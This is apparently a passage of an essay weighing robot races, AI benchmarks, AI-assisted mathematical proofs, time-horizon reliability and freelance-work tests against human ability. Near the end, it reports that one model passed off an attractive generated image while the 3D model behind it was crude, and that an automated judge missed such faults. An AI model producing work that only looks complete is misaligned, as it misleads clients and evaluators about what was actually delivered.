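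Sprinting improved even more. The Indian Express's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025. At the second Games, in August 2026, the same model ran 9.39 seconds in a heat, then 8.86, and finally 8.64. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* gives the corresponding times for 1,500 metres.

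| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The robots raced under different conditions from people. In the 2026 half-marathon, only about 40 percent of them found their own way, and operators steered the rest. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. This decided the race, because it raised a remotely controlled Lightning's time from 48 minutes 19 seconds to about 58 minutes.

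Teams could change batteries at set points and rescue robots that got into trouble. The Straits Times describes robots that tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked, or veered off course after a passing buggy. The faster Lightning hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people helped it up. ECNS attributes a similar fall to the winner, so the winner may not have finished unaided.

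According to Caras y Caretas, only 47 of 102 teams completed the 21-kilometre road course, 18 of them with autonomous robots. If 40 percent of the teams entered autonomous robots, these finished almost as often as the remotely controlled ones, at about 44 percent compared with about 48 percent.

The robots in the 100 metres raced only against each other, and they did not have to stop on their own because they ran into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Mint's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* reports that after the final, sparks flew from some of the machines, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and helpers carried almost all of the robots away on stretchers. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) interviewed the roboticist Dennis Hong after an earlier race. He considered running at this speed a significant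 milestone, but thought it would be harder, and more useful, for robots to stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

The sprinters also lacked some of the body parts that make human athletes versatile. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science (*Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026) that the winners were "barely humanoid". Their makers had removed the hands and wrists and simplified the shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. This saved weight and moved more of the remaining mass towards the trunk, making the limbs easier to swing. Walter also said the robots could only accelerate in a straight line. He presumably meant in the sprint, because Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 and 1,500 metres, which include bends.

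### Better parts or better integration?

The races provide some evidence about the 2024 argument, although they were not designed to test it. Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi attributed Lightning's success to its 95-centimetre legs and its liquid cooling. Cooling matters because heat limits how long a motor can work near its peak power. A Beijing official also credited wear-resistant joints and better batteries. These explanations suggest that improving the parts mattered more than Burden and colleagues expected. But they come from people with an interest in promoting the hardware, and they do not separate the hardware's contribution from the software's.

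Lightning ran on batteries, which store a small fraction of the energy in the same weight of body fat. Burden and colleagues found this to be the largest disadvantage of robot parts, yet Lightning beat the human record without overcoming it. The result fits their view that robots could run much better without animal parts, at least when people can change the batteries.

The races also fit the claim that missing metrics hold engineers back. A race has a clear metric, the finishing time, and teams redesigned their robots to improve it. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres between the half-marathon and the Games. The robots that won the 100 metres could not stop, but this did not affect the result. Teams may also have improved quickly because they had more money and more competitors, so the races do not show how much the metric contributed.

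### Speed, terrain and damage

Burden and colleagues wrote in 2024 that animals of every size were still faster than robots, even on regular ground. Humans are no longer faster at distances from 100 metres to a half-marathon, but some other animals of similar weight still are. A cheetah usually weighs less than a man and can run 100 metres in about six seconds.

Robots may have overtaken people at jumping as well. Live Science reports that a robot cleared 2.88 metres in the standing high jump at the 2026 Games, compared with 95 centimetres a year before. The human high jump record is lower, at 2.45 metres, even though it was set with a run-up, which helps people jump higher.

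The races are much weaker evidence of how robots handle rough terrain. According to Belt and Road Portal (2026), the half-marathon course had more than ten types of terrain, slopes of up to 8 percent and 22 turns. This is harder than a running track, but it is still a road, and some robots tripped on kerbs. The day before, robots could attempt obstacles on a separate course. Zhao (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on 17 'warrior challenges' ahead of half-marathon*, reports that entrants could choose among the obstacles and use remote control, so even this test was lenient.

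Burden and colleagues' claims about damage and heavy loads also stand, because no race required a robot to keep going with a broken leg or several times its own weight on its back. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 humanoid teams failed to complete a simulated firefighting mission in August 2026. The mission required more than running, so the failures can't show whether the robots' legs were at fault.

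The half-marathon also didn't test how far a robot can go without help. Ranger had already walked three times as far on a single charge, though far more slowly and on a smooth track. A fair test of range would forbid battery changes and rescues and continue until the runners could go no further. People would have to carry their own food, but most start with enough body fat to walk for days.

In Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that when a machine does one thing well, people tend to assume it has a human's general competence. Walter suggests the decathlon as a better test of the whole body. A single robot would have to run, jump, throw and pole-vault. It would need hands for the throws and the vault, but the sprinting robots' makers removed their hands.

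## Tests of machine cognition and the dispute over AGI

Specialised programs surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, but they could not do unrelated tasks. The argument over AGI is now mostly about large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. One such model can draft a contract, repair a program and attempt a proof, so researchers can test it on a wider range of tasks. By late 2026 the best models had scored nearly full marks on some very hard tests and had helped to prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for more than a century. There is much less evidence that they are reliable, or that their abilities have no large gaps.

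### Examinations and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of original research-level problems that could occupy a specialist for weeks. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the AGI Society. OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 percent and treats the test as exhausted. A correct number is weaker evidence than a proof, because a solver can sometimes spot a pattern and guess the rest, but guessing can't produce a score this high.

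Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range of knowledge, with about 2,500 expert-written questions from dozens of academic subjects. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Astra scored 57.2 percent using software tools. This score is hard to compare with a human's because no person is an expert in all those subjects. An educated adult would get most of the questions wrong, so a system could do badly without being less intelligent than a person, and a high score mostly shows that it knows more.

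ARC-AGI-3 requires almost no knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, built it from small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark measures both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. Someone who tried every possible move might eventually finish a level without understanding it, but would need far more actions than someone who had worked out the rules.

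This makes ARC-AGI-3 the closest of the three to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Astra's result on it is also the hardest to state, because Astra has two very different scores.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that passes the model information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal connection to the game, and the only thinking the model carries forward is what it chooses to keep in notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

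ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, in the Standard harness, a little reasoning is worse than none. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which are kept for the next move, but this is only a guess.

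The two scores measure different things, and the Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. Astra's best score on it is 62.7 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which combined the effects of a better model and a better harness. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra existed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

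The Provider Adapter seems to me a fairer way to compare machines with people, though ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the other.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and someone who forgot everything except a few written notes after each move would probably play badly too. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which supply all the information a player needs. People with bad memories learn to write useful notes, and a system that writes poor ones lacks that skill.

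Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's 99.9 percent score depended on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank Astra against other models by that score, but it doesn't make the score false, since ARC Prize ran the test itself and will now publish results from both harnesses.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that they did not.

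That result counts only the experience Astra gained inside each game. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice, and Astra had far more of that than any person, though not with these particular games. The games are also simpler than real life, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and each game has a fixed goal.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

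Benchmarks contain problems that people have already solved, but in 2026 language models also began to settle well-known problems that nobody had solved. The most famous results came in the autumn. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that the equations sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is physically impossible. In October, the company published hundreds of further results.

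The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a certain function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with a real part of exactly one half. If this is true, prime numbers are distributed about as regularly as mathematicians had hoped.

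Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had verified it using several independent checking programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, in which they certify "both the statement and the proof". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Luke Sernau and collaborators have since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, and this version has also passed independent checks.

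*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) explains that a Lean check guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement means what mathematicians think it means. Somebody could leave out a condition or accidentally prove something weaker. This is a small worry for the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the version already in Mathlib.

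Other November claims are less secure. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes an Anthropic proof about the difficulty of computing certain formulas. Only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statement matched the original conjecture. A physicist at OpenAI developed a theory of quantum gravity with Astra, but it has no formal proof to check, and other physicists contest it. October's results have had more outside attention. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists mathematicians who independently wrote Lean proofs of several October results, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

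The proof is therefore very probably correct, but how much credit the machine deserves is less clear. By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards promising approaches over about six weeks, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. He works for the company that sells Claude, but his account fits his admission that he doesn't yet understand all of the argument. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, says no human fully understands it yet. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still examining that proof, so a person may also have solved the problem.

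Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is more contentious. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this, Scientific American reports.

Automatic proof checking makes mathematics unusually favourable to machines. Lean checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it, much as a spring balance gives the same reading for an arm and a winch. A model can therefore make thousands of mistakes as long as the checker catches them. Most cognitive work has no such checker. But Claude, unlike a chess program, is not specialised, since versions of the same model also write software and answer letters. It is unclear how far the ability behind the proof extends to work that is harder to check.

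### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues measured breadth directly with their definition of AGI, which covers ten abilities, each worth ten points. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
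| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but three abilities did not improve. Two were retrieval, which includes avoiding invented facts, and speed, which covers reading, writing, reaction time and the use of a pointer. The third and worst was storage, where both models scored zero. To score well on storage, a system would have to remember the gist of a story or film it met earlier, or follow a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder. Most people do this easily, but these models did not keep what they learned in one conversation for the next.

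This helps explain why the harness made such a difference on ARC-AGI-3. Preserving a model's reasoning for the length of a game differs from giving it long-term memory, but a model that lacks either does worse because it loses what it has worked out.

A system can reach a total of 100 only by having every ability, but below 100 the average can hide a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to letting strong abilities offset missing ones. If we instead used the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's total would be zero.

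Human tests may also not transfer to machines. Psychologists identified these abilities from how people's scores on different tests vary together. People who remember digits well usually do well on other kinds of short-term memory, so a short test can stand for a broad ability. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models, which may pass the test without having the broader ability.

The scores are now old. Models have become much better at mathematics since GPT-5, but GPT-5 already had full marks in that area, so the improvement can't raise the total. A newer model's total would depend on whether it has improved at memory, vision and speed. In September 2026 the AGI Society noted that Astra had not been directly tested on several proposed components of general intelligence.

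### Reliability and time horizons

The nearest cognitive equivalent of durability is reliability, or how long a system can work before it makes a mistake that spoils the result. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to this. It gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

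The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in 2025. Suppose that a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which this equals 0.5, which is −ln 0.5/λ, and the 80 percent horizon is −ln 0.8/λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

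T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If Ord's model is right, every system's 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, do not fit Ord's model. On the same set of tasks, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The model would predict an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. GPT-5 comes closer to the model's prediction, which would be 44 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

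Engineers often describe failures with a more flexible formula, in which the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/τ)^k). Here τ sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out. The ratios above give a k of about 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the failure rate per minute appears to be lower on longer tasks.

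This is more likely because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine than because the models get more careful as they go on. A model may complete some tasks that take a person a whole day and still fail at others that take ten minutes, which flattens the curve. Ord's model also has no equivalent of repair, whereas an AI model that tests its own program can often find and correct a mistake.

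Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so the ratio depends partly on the shape METR chose for the curve, and the uncertainty is large. Still, a system that manages half of all five-hour tasks may fail one in five tasks that take less than half an hour, and many jobs need better reliability than that. Even with a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less, and the measured figures suggest that this estimate is optimistic.

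The horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. The task set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

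METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from another news report. He adds that no model reached the human standard on work that depends on judgement.

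That exception matters because a benchmark usually needs tasks with a clear right answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that choosing such tasks makes horizons look longer than they are in real research, where companies' own records show much shorter ones. Newer models may even have become more uneven. The commentator Zvi finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's November successor solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

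### Disagreements over definitions

Huang and Brockman did not define AGI when they declared in September 2026 that it had arrived, but both had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reports that Huang had already said AGI existed, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Someone could accept his earlier claim and still think that machines lack most of what people can do.

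Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from skill, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were not very good. He also thinks predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about.

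Humans are a partial counterexample, because brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not separate in these models as they are in brains. But even if he is right, his definition sets no minimum standard of performance. If AGI must be able to do almost any cognitive task that a person can do, a system that attempts everything but does much of it badly is not yet an AGI.

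Bach objects that the models learn inefficiently. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas could agree with him about how much text and computing power the models use and still disagree about whether to call the result general intelligence, which no benchmark could settle.

ARC Prize's definition is also demanding. An AGI must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. It had already warned, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games test only a small part of what the definition covers.

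The AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to measures of autonomous work. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, and that Astra helped formalise and verify it. If AGI means a single artificial system, combining the best results of several systems can't establish that it exists.

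### Disagreements over facts

Brockman's earlier standard is more testable than Huang's. In the spring he thought OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way to a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer, even if it remained much better at some tasks than others. In September he said he personally thought the company was there. OpenAI's own figures give some reason for doubt. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses typed commands, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These tests could be hard for people too, so the scores do not disprove his claim without human results on the same tasks.

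OpenAI's official definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. Whether machines outperform people at most paid work depends on their performance in real jobs, which a puzzle game doesn't measure.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the facts as well as the definition. In an October 2025 lecture, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that often fail when a problem differs from their training. Astra's strong performance on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it is weaker evidence about messier situations. Marcus's examples, such as a model drawing five hands when asked for three, come from older systems.

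Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten varied tasks as a test, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus returned to the list in his response to Huang. Language models can now arguably do some of these tasks, although human judges would still need to assess the book. Marcus also wrote the ten-ability definition with many others, but he doubts that AGI is the right goal. He prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins.

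Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. The Riemann proof, which Claude produced after his remark, is hard to reconcile with that view as a general claim about language models. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found that OpenAI's October result on a weaker version of the hypothesis combined many familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that his first impression of the full proof was quite different, but mathematicians will need months to work out what is new in it.

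*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers can test this, though not the meaning of "general", by giving the same models tasks in which the goal is vague, the information is incomplete and other people keep changing their minds.

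## Robots and AI systems observed at work

A job includes many tasks that races and benchmarks leave out, such as finding the right materials and noticing and correcting mistakes. By late 2026 machines did a great deal of paid physical and mental work, but usually after people had arranged the work to suit them. The best AI model could complete a wide range of freelance projects from a written brief. No robot had shown a comparable range in manual work, and there was little evidence that AI models or robots could take over a whole job without help.

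### Industrial robots and their fixtures

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. Most are jointed arms that weld car bodies, spray paint, stack boxes or feed parts into other machines. A typical arm can return to within about a tenth of a millimetre of the same point thousands of times a day, which no person can do.

In the simplest case, a technician moves the arm through the positions it needs, and the controller stores and repeats them. The arm doesn't sense where the part is, so a fixture, a frame with clamps and locating pins, holds each part in exactly the same place. If a door panel sits two centimetres too far to the left, an arm without a camera will weld the wrong spot, however precisely it moves. Fences keep people out of the way, so the arm can move fast without having to detect them.

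Robot hands are specialised too. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the most common type is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. One German manufacturer sells more than 1,000 varieties. The other common type is the suction cup. It lifts soft packages faster than any other method, so parcel packaging has changed to suit it. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

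### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Humanoid robots are supposed to make it unnecessary to rearrange workplaces for machines. A robot shaped like a person could in principle use a workplace's existing shelves, tools and doorways, and switch between tasks as a person does. So far, companies have mostly given humanoids narrow tasks.

In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on 11 months of work at a BMW car plant in South Carolina. Its robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture, where ordinary industrial arms took over. Figure counted more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time, or about 72 an hour. It gave a target of zero human interventions per shift, which does not show how often people actually stepped in.

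Agility Robotics announced in the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had worked since mid-2024. That is about 280 boxes per working day, while a person moving one box a minute would handle 480 in an eight-hour shift. The total is small for a year and a half, though the robots may have stood idle much of the time for reasons unrelated to their ability.

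In early 2026, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. All these figures come from companies that sell the robots, and none measures the hours between failures. UBTech's is the easiest to believe, because a company has little reason to understate its product's performance.

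These robots do useful work, but each does one repetitive task with objects of known shape. Most humanoids are still learning, either in simulators or with a person operating them remotely, according to Scientific American. The machines that outran people in Beijing have not improved as much at using their hands.

### Touch and contact forces

Picking something up requires the right force as well as the right position. If two fingers pinch an object, friction must support its weight, so each finger has to press with a force of at least N = mg/2μ, where m is the object's mass, g is 9.8 newtons per kilogram and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5, but more than 7 if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. A paper cup might collapse under the larger force. A camera can't measure the friction or the force directly.

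Small errors of position can also produce large forces. When a hand pushes a distance x too far against something springy, the extra force is F = kx, where k is the stiffness. At 10 newtons per millimetre, a reasonable value for a firm grip on a hard object, an error of three millimetres adds 30 newtons. Soft objects produce less force for the same error, but they change shape. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, points out that a wooden block can rest on only six sides, whereas a towel can bunch up in countless ways.

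People manage all this largely by touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, in time for the fingers to tighten. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and tension.

Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, could not pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long to light one. She could still see the match and feel the forces in the rest of her hand. The demonstration doesn't prove that a machine needs fingertip sensors, because it involved only one person, who had no time to adapt to the loss and still lit the match eventually.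 But a factory would probably not want a worker who took four times as long at every small task.

### Brooks's argument against learning from video

In September 2025 Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity through their makers' training methods. Figure planned to train its robots on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had switched from motion-capture suits and remote operation to video from workers wearing five cameras. Both companies hoped that training on enough examples would work for dexterity as it had for language models.

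Brooks thinks this misreads the earlier successes. In each case, engineers already knew how to capture the relevant information. Programs that learned to transcribe speech usually used processing that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs, rather than starting with the raw microphone signal. Image recognition used a network structure inspired by the visual system of cats and monkeys, and language models start from text, which people invented to record language. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, which people cannot yet record and replay as they do sound. A video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press, and Brooks concludes that no amount of video will supply that information.

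He also doubts that the robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most systems learn a policy, which maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. People seem to follow a plan with several stages and adjust it by touch as they go.

Rodney Brooks forecasts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His rule of thumb is that robot technology needs at least a decade of improvement after a good laboratory demonstration, and he thinks nobody has given one yet. Agility's warehouse robots don't contradict this forecast, because moving identical boxes requires hardly any dexterity. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang had said the problem was only a few years from being solved. Both men have commercial interests, as Huang's company sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with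 humanoids for investment.

Brooks's argument about forces is stronger than his argument about history. Vision transformers, a later kind of image model, dropped most of the structure he credits and still did well when trained on enough images. Brooks admits he was surprised by how much language models can do without any experience of the physical world. Video also contains indirect evidence of force, such as a sponge flattening or a fingertip turning white. Whether that evidence is enough for fine work is an empirical question.

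Most recently, Anthropic, a developer of general AI models, reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's claim that Fable 5.2 controlled physical robots on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do, including unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot and camera images, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic predicted that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field.

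This is some evidence against Brooks, because a model that used only vision and learned mostly from other material outperformed specialised controllers, but it doesn't yet answer his main point. Simulated contact is simpler than real contact, and a company can choose which videos of physical robots to publish. A success rate on real objects that are slippery and easily damaged, along with how long the robot takes compared with a person, would be much more informative.

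### The Remote Labor Index

Evidence about mental work is better, because researchers can give an AI system the same files as a human worker and compare the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, data analysis and music production. They took the professionals 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

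For each project, an AI system receives the client's brief and input files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as complete only if the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators judge the work as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues found that a submission could meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. Three evaluators decide by majority, with 94.4 percent agreement between them, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

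When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking at 41.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8. Because the index has only 240 projects, the leader's score has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise.

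Better models don't account for all of the improvement. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes changes made to the test in July. The models got a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but the 2025 systems were tested without them.

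The early systems often failed in basic ways. According to Scale Labs, 45.6 percent of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete, and some showed a house whose design changed between views. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later failed in a way that was harder to spot. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tested missed many such faults. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25 percent.

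The index also complicates the idea of a time horizon, because the models did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. They could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

The 41 percent score is measured against the freelancers' own finished work, so the freelancers score 100 percent by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might well fall short on some projects, and no individual could do professional work in all 23 fields covered, from architecture to audio. The best model probably has a wider range than any single person.

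However, Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, and they made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the project. A complete brief helps an AI model much as a fixture helps a robot arm, because somebody has already found out what the client wants and supplied the necessary materials. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about this index and two others. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could automate a whole profession.

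### Open-ended research and human intervention

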